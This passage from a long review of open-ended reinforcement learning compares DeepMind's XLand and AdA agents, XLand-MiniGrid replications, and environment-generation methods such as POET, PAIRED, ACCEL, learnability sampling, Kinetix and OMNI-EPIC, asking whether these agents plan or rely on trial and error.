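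The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, on which the final agent averaged 585 points. In capture the flag, it usually took the opponent's cube and found its way home, whereas the best agent of the fourth generation often got lost. The agent had never played this game, but the game's formula was a new combination of the kinds of statement used in the training games, such as which floor a cube is on.

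Fine-tuning raised the agent's score on a selection of the hand-made tasks from 39% of the maximum to 77%. The agent trained for 100 million more steps on each task, which took about 30 minutes and was a two-thousandth of the steps it had taken in its last generation. An untrained network given the same fine-tuning reached 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it corresponds to further evolution, as in the digital populations that re-adapted quickly, and not to learning within a lifetime.

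### Variety was not enough

Stooke and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by retraining agents without them. An agent trained from scratch with the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Agents did significantly worse when the researchers removed either dynamic task generation or self reward-play. When they removed both, and also removed a related change to how the agent values future reward, the agent learned nothing useful.

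A second set of experiments began with imitation of an earlier agent, as in the third generation, and measured the score at the 10th percentile:

- Replacing population-based training with eight separate agents lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Also replacing the specialised network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%.
- Removing dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%.

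The generator could produce the same variety of games with or without the filters. Variety therefore did little to help an agent when tasks weren't matched to its ability, probably because most of them were too hard or too easy. This makes XLand less like a natural habitat, which doesn't adjust its difficulty to suit the animals.

These experiments show that the choice of tasks mattered, but not how much variety the agents needed, because none of them reduced the number of games or worlds. The CoinRun and regression experiments provide better evidence on that question.

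### Habits with some help from the designers

Stooke and colleagues describe much of the agent's behaviour as heuristic and examine three examples. In each, it helps to separate what the agent learned from what its designers supplied.

The agent can switch between the options in its goal. In one task, it could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It first aimed for the floor, but saw the sphere about 2.5 seconds into the episode and took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

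The network's goal-attention module makes such switches easy. It estimates the future reward for the whole goal, and for each option if the agent were to pursue it until the end of the episode. When an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the network bases its next action on that option. Training also pushes the two kinds of estimate into agreement. The agent had to learn what each option was worth in a given scene, but its designers built in the comparison. The module compares expected rewards without predicting the actions that would earn them, so this is not planning.

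The agent also tries things until it recognises success. In another task, it had to place a purple cube near a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, reshuffled them and looked again. After about 50 seconds it found the right arrangement and stopped.

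Two parts of the training probably encouraged the agent to shuffle objects until its goal looked true and then leave them alone, which is a heuristic rather than a plan. First, the network had an extra output that predicted whether each relevant statement in its goal was true, and the training algorithm corrected those predictions against the real state of the world. The agent was therefore trained directly to recognise success, even though it never saw its reward. Second, self reward-play rewarded the first two generations for changing things until their goal became true or false, and each later generation began by imitating the one before.

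In one task, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor in a world with no ramps. The training generator never produced such worlds. The agent sometimes made its own ramp by throwing objects around until a slab landed with one edge on the upper floor. It then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind shows several ways agents reached the pyramid, but says such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently.

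The LessWrong post *Did they or didn't they learn tool use* asks whether the ramps were a real ability or a cherry-picked success. It points out that the agents earned nothing on "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-made task in which they had to use objects to reach a higher floor. They also failed whenever a task required several ramps. The ramp therefore seems to have come from the same habit of moving things around. However, the agent still had to freeze the slab and climb it to benefit from its luck.

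### Did the agent learn during an episode?

The cube task doesn't show that an agent trying several arrangements is learning from its mistakes. Its later attempts may have been no better informed than the first, since random reshuffling would also succeed eventually.

A different experiment gives some indirect evidence. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent one goal for 450 steps, then replaced it with another and measured the score over the next 900. For comparison, they wiped the agent's memory at the moment of the change. The two versions scored almost exactly the same. The team took this as a sign that the agent copes well with a new goal, which is fair. But the agent with its memory intact had already spent a minute in that world, and this experience brought no visible benefit. If it had learned where things were, it should have reached its new target sooner. (The goals had only one statement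 each and the co-players stood still, so there may have been little to gain.)

### Inside the network

To see what information the network stored, the team recorded its internal activity over 30,000 episodes. They sorted the recordings with a Kohonen network, a grid of reference points that arranges itself so that similar patterns of activity fall close together. They counted a fact about the game as present in the activity if they could tell from a recording's place on the grid whether the fact was true, with at least 80% accuracy.

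By this standard, the network represented whether the episode had just begun, whether the agent was holding something, and whether it was in a rewarding state, but not the truth of every statement in the goal. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent keeps track mainly of what is relevant to the option it is pursuing.

These are facts about the present. Nobody looked for representations of the agent's future route or the future positions of objects, as Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues later did in Sokoban networks, so the results don't show whether the agent had a plan.

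### A world without traps

The agent's failures on hand-made tasks are more revealing. In one task, a chasm separates the agent from its target, and anything that falls in can't get out. The agent needs to build a bridge, but it walks into the chasm. Every playable area in training had a way out, so the agent had never needed to avoid getting trapped.

The absence of traps also helps explain why trial and error worked so well, since an agent that can undo almost any move loses only time on a bad guess. XLand had far more variety than Sokoban but required much less foresight, because one bad push in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable. A designer could test whether irreversible moves are important for producing planners by adding chasms to the generator and seeing whether the agents start to look ahead.

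In another task, the agent had to lead a second player to a particular floor. The second player followed the agent everywhere, so the agent only had to go there and wait. It never found this out, because it did not test how the other player would respond to its movements. It apparently experimented with objects but not with players. After 30 minutes of fine-tuning, it could do the task consistently.

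### The debate over planning

Some early readers saw the work as a major step. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #159* (2021) is subtitled "Building agents that know how to experiment". A LessWrong discussion with the same title as DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, opens with a post comparing the work to GPT-1, the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT language models. The post describes the work as a proof of concept and predicts that more computation will lead to much more capable agents.

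The most detailed critic in that discussion objects that the laws of physics never change, that the goals use only a simple form of logic, and that in some tasks the agent seems to try vaguely relevant things at random until something works. The critic considers this trial and error less impressive than planning in advance. The critic adds that recognising success is relatively easy, because once a system has turned the picture into a 3D model, ordinary handwritten code can check whether the goal has been met.

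Trial and error is arguably an achievement in itself. The agent has to choose the right objects, shuffle them only when it has no better option, and stop as soon as the goal is met, all of which are hard for trained agents to learn. This is good evidence that the agent is competent, but the strategy still isn't planning. The agent's training in judging which statements were true also helped it recognise when to stop.

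The argument about physics bears more directly on the comparison with evolution. The original poster objected that humans and their ancestors also evolved under unchanging physical laws. The critic answered that people still have to learn a great deal about the physical world. A Bronze Age blacksmith's sophisticated knowledge of materials, for instance, did not come from genes. The critic has the stronger case. Fixed laws can leave a lot to discover, but XLand's objects behave much the same way in every episode, so training can store what the agent needs to know about them in its weights.

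The other behaviours that Stooke and colleagues describe are also consistent with a collection of good rules. As the seeker in hide and seek, the fourth-generation agent stood still once it saw its opponent and didn't anticipate when the opponent was about to leave its view. The final agent followed right behind its opponent, which makes prediction largely unnecessary. In a game like rock, paper, scissors with coloured spheres, the final agent stole the yellow sphere from an opponent that wanted only that one, rather than going for the purple sphere, which beats yellow.

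Richens and colleagues' proof about world models doesn't settle the question either. It applies to agents that can complete long sequences of subgoals, whereas an XLand goal describes a single situation. When a sequence has only one subgoal, the proof sets no limit on the error in the agent's world model.

The network may also have been too small for us to infer much about larger ones from the results. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* puts it at about 3.5 million weights, fewer than the number of synapses in a fruit fly's brain. The paper estimates that the whole training run took 7.8 × 10²² calculations, but this figure relies on guesses about the number of agents in the population and how efficiently the hardware ran.

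### Rivals and partners

Other players are part of every task in XLand, so the environment isn't purely ecological. Even in the same landscape, the agent's best action depends on what the other players do. If the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere, and a rival takes the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow. If the rival tags on sight, the agent may need to hide or tag first.

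The pressure from other players also grew during training. From the third generation on, the filters selected stronger opponents and more competitive games, though no one had explicitly designed them to favour either.

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final agent as it trained and matched every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although hide and seek was not among the training games and the versions had never trained against each other. In a game of chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later versions cooperated more when playing copies of themselves but tended to dominate when playing much earlier versions.

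Biologists who favour the social intelligence hypothesis would expect rivals and partners to matter at least as much as terrain. The generated games always had two or three players, though a co-player sometimes stood still. An experiment could measure how much active co-players contributed to the agents' competence by training some agents only with motionless co-players and others with active ones, in the same worlds.

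## AdA: agents that work out hidden rules by trial

The XLand agents had little to find out about how a world worked. DeepMind's next agent, the Adaptive Agent (AdA), faced rules that changed from task to task and were often hidden. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports that AdA improved with practice on more than 80% of unfamiliar tasks, although its weights stayed fixed. Of all the agents so far, it is the most like a forager arriving in an unfamiliar habitat. It clearly learned within its lifetime, but there is little evidence that it planned, and it failed when a task required something its training almost never had.

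### Rules that the agent has to discover

The new environment, XLand 2.0, adds production rules. Each has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects, which may be empty. When the condition is met, the objects in it vanish and any new ones appear. The game can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that a rule exists, or it can hide just one of the objects or the relation that triggers the rule.

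The generator builds each task backwards from its goal. If the goal is to hold a black cube, for example, the generator adds one to four rules that the agent must trigger to make the cube. It then adds up to ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up the objects the agent needs and produce nothing useful. An agent that triggers every rule it can find may therefore make the task unsolvable.

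A training episode consists of one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends.

| | XLand (2021) | XLand 2.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| How objects behave | The same in every task | Extra rules that differ from task to task |
| Goal | Several statements joined by "and" and "or" | One statement |
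| The agent's own reward | Hidden | Visible after every step |
| Memory | Wiped after one two-minute attempt | Kept for up to six short trials |
| Irreversible mistakes | None in the terrain | Dead-end rules, until the next trial |

The rules change between lifetimes but stay the same within each one, and these are the conditions in which Stephens expects learning to be useful. Four of the hand-made test tasks look identical at the start and differ only in their hidden rules, so no fixed response to what the agent sees could be right for all four.

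Unlike AdA, a foraging animal that eats a poisonous fruit may not get a second trial. Each trial of a task also starts with every object in the same place, so AdA can improve by remembering a route as well as by working out a rule. The overall scores don't separate these two kinds of improvement.

### Wrong Pair Disappears

In the test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One of two hidden rules produces the cube when the right objects come together, and the other destroys objects that the agent needs to make it. The landscape blocks much of the agent's view and has ledges that the agent can drop from but not climb back up.

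In its early trials, AdA tries different combinations of objects until it either makes the cube or reaches the dead end. If it reaches the dead end, it can't get any reward for the rest of that trial, but the next trial restores the missing objects. Once AdA has found the right combination, it repeats that combination in later trials and collects the objects faster, which increases its score because it gets reward for every moment that it holds the cube. By the eighth trial, its score is close to that of a copy that had extra training on the test tasks.

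### Practice, and the comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks, none of which used a landscape or a combination of goal and rules from training. They gave it between 1 and 13 trials and scored only the last one, as a share of the best last-trial reward earned by the copy of AdA with extra training. The score improved most between one trial and two. With only one trial, AdA did as well as an agent trained solely on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt hadn't made it worse at first attempts. A separate agent, also trained on two-player cooperative games, improved on almost 90% of its test tasks.

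The comparison with people used 100 players, who attempted 30 hand-made tasks after 23 practice tasks. Researchers can't reset a person's memory, so each player met each task only once, with 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. Both the median human score and AdA's rose with the number of trials, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply.

The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also plotted each group's results relative to its own best score. This makes the speed of improvement easier to compare but removes any difference in final skill. Some tasks also depended heavily on control. In one that AdA could solve and people couldn't, all the rules were visible, but the player had to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any over the edge.

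There are other reasons to be cautious about the match with humans. The team chose AdA's training settings partly by its scores on these same 30 tasks, so although the tasks were new to the agent, its developers had already used them. Five of the tasks have no production rules and test only navigation and memory for places. AdA had also trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to a century or more of play. In the mapping used so far, that training corresponds to evolution, so the match shows only that AdA needed about as few trials as people did once it had "evolved" in XLand.

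### The tool that AdA never learned to use

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, but AdA could not. The player has to bring two objects close together, but hidden rules destroy either object if the player lifts or touches it, so the player must push them with a third object. According to Bauer and colleagues, situations that require using one object as a tool to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

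Demonstrations didn't help AdA. A human expert controlled its body for the first trial and solved the task while AdA received the usual observations, but AdA still failed when it took over. The copy with extra training on the hand-made tasks couldn't solve it either.

In another task, by contrast, one demonstration was enough. AdA had to find a yellow cube, but without a demonstration it tended to go to a black cube in the other direction. After watching an expert go to the yellow cube, it did the same. AdA could usually reproduce a solution that involved one or two production rules, but with three or more it tended to remember only some of them and go back to exploring. A demonstration seems to help AdA choose among things it can already do, without teaching it a new skill.

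AdA plausibly failed because tool use was rare in its training, but Bauer and colleagues did not test this by adding tool-use tasks and retraining the agent. Parker and Gibson's extractive foraging hypothesis would lead us to expect a similar failure in an animal whose ancestors never had to get at food inside a shell.

### How much variety mattered

AdA provides more direct evidence on variety than the earlier XLand work, because Bauer and colleagues varied the size of the task pool. The small pool had 200 million tasks, made by pairing 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games, where a game is a goal and its rules. The large pool had 25 billion, from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. They trained networks of two sizes on each pool, with 23 million and 75 million weights in the main memory. Both sizes scored higher after training on the large pool, especially on the tasks that were hardest for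 them, and the larger network gained more.

These totals are misleading, though, because no network came close to using up even the small pool. Each network trained for 25 billion steps and played every task it accepted 30 times. Even if every episode had been as short as possible, a network could have trained on only about 11 million tasks, and the true number was probably nearer one million. How often the landscapes and games recurred probably mattered more than the size of the pool. Over a million tasks, each landscape in the small pool would appear about 250 times and each game about 20 times. In the large pool, each landscape would appear about 20 times and each game about twice. The team increased the number of landscapes and games together, so we can't tell which helped more.

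A second experiment kept the games the same and varied only the landscapes. Some networks trained in thousands of different worlds, while others trained in a single empty room with 5,000 arrangements of objects. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones. In the varied worlds, performance kept improving up to at least 75 million weights. Variety in the terrain seems to matter even when the rules vary just as much in both groups, but each group started by imitating a different teacher network, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the teachers' effect from the terrain's.

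As in the original XLand, choosing tasks to suit the agent helped a lot. Networks trained on random tasks did much worse, both on their first trial and after practice. The best method favoured tasks on which the agent still predicted its future reward poorly in the last trial. Poor predictions in earlier trials are less informative, because an exploring agent is bound to meet surprises.

Memory mattered as well. Bauer and colleagues compared three networks of the same total size on the same pool of tasks:

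- A plain recurrent network, which squeezes its whole past into one running summary, failed to adapt.
- A recurrent network that could also look back at stored moments from its past, by a mechanism called attention, did nearly as well as the best.
- A transformer, which relies on attention throughout, did best.

Varied tasks that reward learning within a lifetime can therefore fail to produce it if the network has no good way to retrieve what happened a minute ago.

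Lifetime length also had an effect, as it did in the bandit game. Agents trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. When the team raised the training maximum to 24 and extended the memory to match, agents kept improving over episodes of more than half an hour.

All these comparisons trained only one network per setting, using a single random seed. To justify this, the team trained five copies of one version from different starting weights. The copies' median scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable. This suggests that the large differences between settings aren't due to the choice of seed, but results may vary more where training only just favours adaptation, since the bandit networks split into two types near such a boundary.

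### Did AdA search before it acted?

AdA did learn a predictive model, which uses memory of the episode to predict rewards, future returns and AdA's likely actions up to four steps ahead. AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so four steps take about half a second, far too short to foresee the result of carrying one object across a room to another.

The training algorithm, Muesli, uses this model to improve the policy. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021), in *Muesli*, designed it to match MuZero without doing MuZero's tree search. During training, the algorithm looks one step ahead to estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better that action is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. It then sets a target for the policy:

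$$\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{adv}(s,a),-c,c)\big)$$

Here π(a|s) is the current probability of action a in situation s, and clipping keeps the estimated advantage between −c and c. Hessel and colleagues set c to 1, so one update multiplies an action's weight by between 0.37 and 2.7 before the probabilities are rescaled. The network then trains towards the target.

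AdA chooses its actions directly from its policy network, with no built-in search to compare predicted futures. The transformer might still have learned some kind of search, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan without a search procedure. But Bauer and colleagues didn't examine AdA's internal activity for plans or for beliefs about the hidden rules.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" describes AdA's behaviour as "hypothesis-driven exploration". The phrase fits what an observer sees, but a much simpler strategy would also work in Wrong Pair Disappears: try a combination, avoid it if the objects vanish, and repeat it if it produces the cube. An agent following this strategy would still be learning, because it would have to remember the results, but it wouldn't need to represent a rule or predict the result of an experiment.

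In the half-hour episodes, a longer memory kept improving AdA's scores, which counts against the simplest version, in which the agent remembers only its last trial. Another result makes AdA look less like a deliberate experimenter. It can see how many trials remain, and in the bandit game a longer lifetime can make it worth giving up early reward to gain information. But its first-trial score was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight, so if it explored more when it had more time, this had no visible effect on that score.

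This could be the right policy for XLand 2.0. When an agent has to find the rule before it can earn any reward, exploring is much the same as trying to score. The training may also have discouraged patience, because it counted reward from every trial and gave less weight to later rewards.

AdA could also have relied heavily on recognising familiar elements in its test tasks. XLand 2.0 has only four shapes and three colours, which makes 12 kinds of object and 78 possible pairs, including pairs of the same kind. Across tens of thousands of training games, AdA must have seen nearly every pair many times. The test games combined familiar parts in new ways, so they show that AdA can work out which of many familiar rules apply, but not whether it could discover a new kind of rule.

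### Open versions and harder tests

DeepMind did not release XLand, so other researchers built their own version. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) recreates XLand's rules and goals in a 2D grid world that runs millions of steps per second. In the main experiments, the agent can't see the goal or the rules. Objects also start in new positions after every reset, so the agent can't improve just by retracing its steps.

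Their agent was still far from optimal after 25 trials per task, and on the most varied set of tasks even a trillion training steps, ten times as many as AdA had, were not enough. The agent was much simpler than AdA and had the kind of plain recurrent memory that had also failed in DeepMind's comparison, so this isn't really a failed replication. The result suggests that more experience doesn't make up for an unsuitable memory.

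Nikulin and his co-authors also tested the agent on types of goal left out of training. The agent did much worse on these than on familiar types, even in the easiest set of tasks, which has no production rules. Training still included every type of rule, however, so this experiment doesn't test new kinds of rule either.

A different approach is to have a network imitate the process of learning. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues recorded the complete training histories of agents on 28,876 grid-world tasks for the data set in *XLand-100B* (2024). They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far, a method called algorithm distillation. If the network has learned how agents improve, it should improve on a new task in the same way.

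The method that imitates other agents improved only a little with practice on unseen tasks. A version trained on the simplest games, which have a hidden goal but no production rules, raised its average return on 1,024 unseen tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 attempts. The agents it had imitated finished at about 0.92 on their own tasks. On games with production rules, the method performed worse as the chains of rules grew longer, even on tasks it had trained on. A second method, which predicts the best action from any sample of experience in the task, did not adapt usefully even in the simplest games. Nikulin, Zisman and their co-authors also point out that every task in the collection has the same underlying structure, a branching tree of rules that leads to a goal.

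Networks that learn from context can do more than repeat what worked, at least in navigation. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), transformers that had seen only a roundabout path to a reward took the shortest route, often through places that didn't appear in their context. They also outperformed standard learning algorithms given the same experience, which the paper attributes to assumptions the networks had acquired from training on related tasks. A shortcut through unseen territory is better evidence of a world model than AdA's repeated solutions, but the networks had trained on many similar spaces, and a reliable guess about how such spaces fit together would also help them find shortcuts.

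In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), agents practise on goals they set themselves before facing two sets of a million XLand-MiniGrid tasks. The designers still choose which features of the world can count as a goal, and according to the paper, this choice affects how well the practice transfers. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies AdA's basic arrangement, several attempts with memory kept between them, to language models. The models train on games such as Minesweeper and are tested on others such as Mastermind.

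XLand-MiniGrid could also help settle what such agents learn about hidden rules. Its simulator stores every rule, and *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to compute the exact sequence of subgoals that solves each task, for use in training. Researchers could also use the stored rules to train probes like those in the Sokoban studies. If a probe could read the correct rule from an agent's memory after a failed trial, before the agent had triggered that rule, the agent would have inferred something from its failure. If the rule became readable only after the agent had stumbled on the solution, the agent would be better described as using trial and error with a good memory.

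## Environments generated in response to the learner

Most level generators draw the next level without regard to how the agent did on the last one, much as a climate changes whether or not the animals in it can cope. XLand's task filters were an exception, because they skipped games that were too hard or too easy. Other algorithms go further and build new levels around what the agent can't yet do. Some of the resulting agents solve terrains and mazes that agents trained in other ways can't. But random sampling has proved surprisingly hard to beat, and one of the most impressive results seems to come from a simple rule of thumb.

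### Terrains that evolve with their walkers

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested it with a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers describes each terrain's stump height, gap width, step size, number of steps and ground roughness. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

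POET begins with flat ground and one untrained network, then repeats three operations:

1. When an agent scores at least 200 on its terrain, POET makes altered copies of that terrain. It keeps a copy only if a current agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, and it gives priority to copies that differ most from earlier terrains. It holds about 20 terrains at a time and drops the oldest to make room.
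2. Each agent trains on its own terrain. The algorithm tests 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the weights towards the versions that did better.
3. At intervals, POET tries the agents on one another's terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

Agents trained from scratch on POET's hard terrains made almost no progress. For each of five such terrains, the best of five attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The agents had learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling.

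In a fairer comparison, an agent received the same computation as POET and trained on a sequence of terrains that became steadily more like the target. This agent often solved the easiest of three classes of POET terrain but fell well short on the other two. Its training was somewhat like a climate that changes steadily in one direction, and Potts thinks adaptability could not evolve in such a climate.

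POET's success on the hardest terrains seems to have depended on moving agents between terrains. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along on bent knees. A copy of it moved to a terrain with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it replaced the shuffler. After further training it scored 349, while the shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. Training on flat ground alone would probably never have produced the better gait, since another 3,000 rounds there barely changed the shuffler. About half of all replacement attempts succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched off the transfers, POET solved no terrain in the hardest class.

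The comparison favours POET in one way, because Wang and colleagues picked the target terrains from those POET had already solved, so they could not have found any that the gradual method solves and POET doesn't. Each agent is a specialist with a small network and no memory, trained on one fixed course. POET's varied terrains therefore produced a population of agents with different skills, but Wang and colleagues did not show that any single agent was versatile.

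### Why regret picks the learnable level

Wang and colleagues set POET's limits of 50 and 300 points by hand, for one kind of walker. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a criterion that should work in any game. They train an adversary to build levels that maximise the agent's regret, the best achievable return minus the agent's own. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point for reaching a goal, less if it is slow, and nothing if it never arrives:

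| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: an empty room that the agent has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Impossible: a goal with walls on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable: a goal behind a wall with a gap that the agent usually misses | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Random sampling does not favor any of the three levels. An adversary rewarded for regret chooses the level with the gap, whereas one rewarded for the agent's failures would choose the level with the sealed goal, where the agent's return is lowest but the agent can learn nothing.

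An adversary that maximises regret can also choose the easier of two unsolved levels. If the best possible return in a long maze is only 0.5, an agent that always fails there has a regret of 0.5, which is still less than its regret on the level with the gap. Once the agent has learned to find the gap, the long maze gives the higher regret, so the levels get harder as the agent improves.

In most games nobody knows the best achievable return. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which plays the same levels. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the first agent's average. On an impossible level both agents get nothing, and so does the adversary. (The estimate has a blind spot, because a solvable level that neither agent can solve yet also scores zero.)

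If training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents against one another may never reach an equilibrium. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy for goal misgeneralization also aims to minimize worst-case regret.

The researchers tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent sees only the area near it. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and then the blocks one at a time, and the routes to the goal became longer as training went on. The researchers then tested the agents in two difficult human-designed mazes. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts in one and 18% in the other. Agents trained on randomly placed blocks never solved either maze, and those trained against an adversary trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10% and 0% of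 attempts. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five agents, but random blocks evidently prepared agents poorly for long corridors.

### Edited mazes and the left-hand rule

An adversary is difficult to train because it gets feedback on a level only after placing dozens of blocks. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) is an earlier alternative that needs no adversary. It generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. As levels get larger, however, a random generator becomes less likely to produce a useful one.

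*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) describes ACCEL, an algorithm that edits levels that have already proved useful. In the maze experiments, it started with empty rooms. After the agent trained on a level, ACCEL added or removed a few blocks or moved the goal, then tested the agent on the result. It kept the edited level for later training only if the estimated regret was high.

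Small edits can change what the agent must do while leaving its first view much the same. In one family of edited mazes, the goal is to the left in one version, but a block closes the left-hand route in another. The agent can't tell at the start which maze it is in, so it has to explore. Hidden variation of this kind should favour learning within a lifetime, and the agent has a memory that lets it learn this way.

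Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested their agents in generated mazes of 51 by 51 cells, where an episode could last over 5,000 steps, about ten times as long as in training. ACCEL's agents reached the goal 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while agents trained by the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left as they moved. In a maze without loops, an agent that follows this rule eventually gets everywhere without needing a map or a plan.

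This result is good for training but disappointing for anyone who hopes that harder levels will produce agents that plan. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, mazes that one rule can solve count as a single kind of task, however complicated they become.

In principle, searching for mazes with high regret should expose a rule such as following the left-hand wall. An agent that uses this rule can circle forever in a maze with a free-standing block of walls, so its regret there is high and ACCEL should keep that maze for training. This only works if the algorithm estimates regret accurately.

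The same paper also tests ACCEL on POET's walker, training one generalist instead of a population of specialists. The generalist succeeded 12% of the time on new terrains from the hardest class, compared with 1% for PLR. It did poorly on six terrains that POET had solved, although in nine of ten training runs the agent solved at least one of them at least once in 100 tries. ACCEL reached terrains of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's simulated steps.

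### Random levels are hard to beat

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the usual estimates measure regret. They used JaxNav, in which a simulated robot steers around obstacles with range sensors. One common estimate is the agent's highest return so far on a level minus the return its network predicts. Another averages the amounts by which the agent's results exceed the network's predictions. Both depend on predictions that may be poor, especially when the robot can sense little of its surroundings.

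The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. The first estimate of regret rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although true regret should fall as that rate rises. The second was so noisy that it gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. Agents trained by these methods therefore spent much of their time practising on levels they could already solve.

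Rutherford and colleagues replaced regret with a simpler measure, which they call learnability:

$$\text{learnability}=p\,(1-p)$$

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Their method typically samples 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and draws about half of the training levels from these and half at random. It works only where success is a matter of yes or no and the game involves no chance.

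The differences between methods were smaller than the earlier papers might suggest. With a single robot, all the methods, including random sampling, did about equally well on average across 10,000 new solvable levels. Training on learnable levels helped on each agent's worst levels. With four robots in the same world, the learnability method clearly outperformed random sampling, but the methods based on estimated regret did not. In a standard maze game, most methods also scored about the same on hand-designed mazes, so ACCEL's large lead in the giant mazes may not carry over to other tests.

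This is a weaker objection to the theory than to the estimates of regret. In the single-robot game, the researchers could tell which levels were solvable, so they could remove the impossible ones and select from the rest by something close to true regret. An agent trained this way did about as well as one trained on learnable levels. When they used the same score without removing the impossible levels, training went badly because those levels scored highest.

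True regret and learnability also differ for a level that is solvable but that the agent never solves, with regret at its maximum and learnability at zero. Whether such a level is worth practising probably depends on whether the agent can make any progress on it by chance.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a tougher test because its levels vary far more than mazes do. A program assembles random two-dimensional machines from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one. A level can be a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. In preliminary experiments, neither PLR nor ACCEL improved on random sampling, so Matthews and colleagues trained on learnable levels.

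After 5 billion steps, the agents could solve many of 74 hand-made levels on the first attempt. They solved most of the small levels and fewer of the medium ones. Their progress on the large ones was slow and uneven, perhaps because more of the large random levels were impossible. An agent could also steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target, doing very well with a car and less well with a snake or randomly assembled machines.

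In one level, a car must jump a gap to reach its goal. It first has to back away to build up speed, which immediately loses reward. Agents trained only on this level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never trained on it, succeeded about 5% of the time, and became reliable after a little extra training. As with POET's upright walker, training on other tasks taught a skill that training on the task itself did not. But Matthews and colleagues found this on only 2 of the 74 levels.

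### Worlds from large models

All the generators so far depend on a list of parts that a person wrote. A maze generator can't add a lever that isn't on its list, even if the lever would produce high regret. A program that could build anything could instead go on forever making learnable but pointless variations, such as shifting a football robot's goal by a few centimetres each time.

*OMNI* (2023) proposed using language models to choose interesting tasks, on the grounds that the models have learned what people find interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how fast the agent was improving. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues extended the idea by having a language model also write the tasks as code.

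The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have solved or failed. A language model reads some of these and proposes a new task in plain words. It then writes code for the world, the reward and the test of success, and a separate check discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. An agent trains on the task, usually starting from a network that solved a similar one. If the agent fails, the language model can simplify the task for another attempt.

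In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. After an agent couldn't push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box. The agents solved 16 tasks in this run and failed 6.

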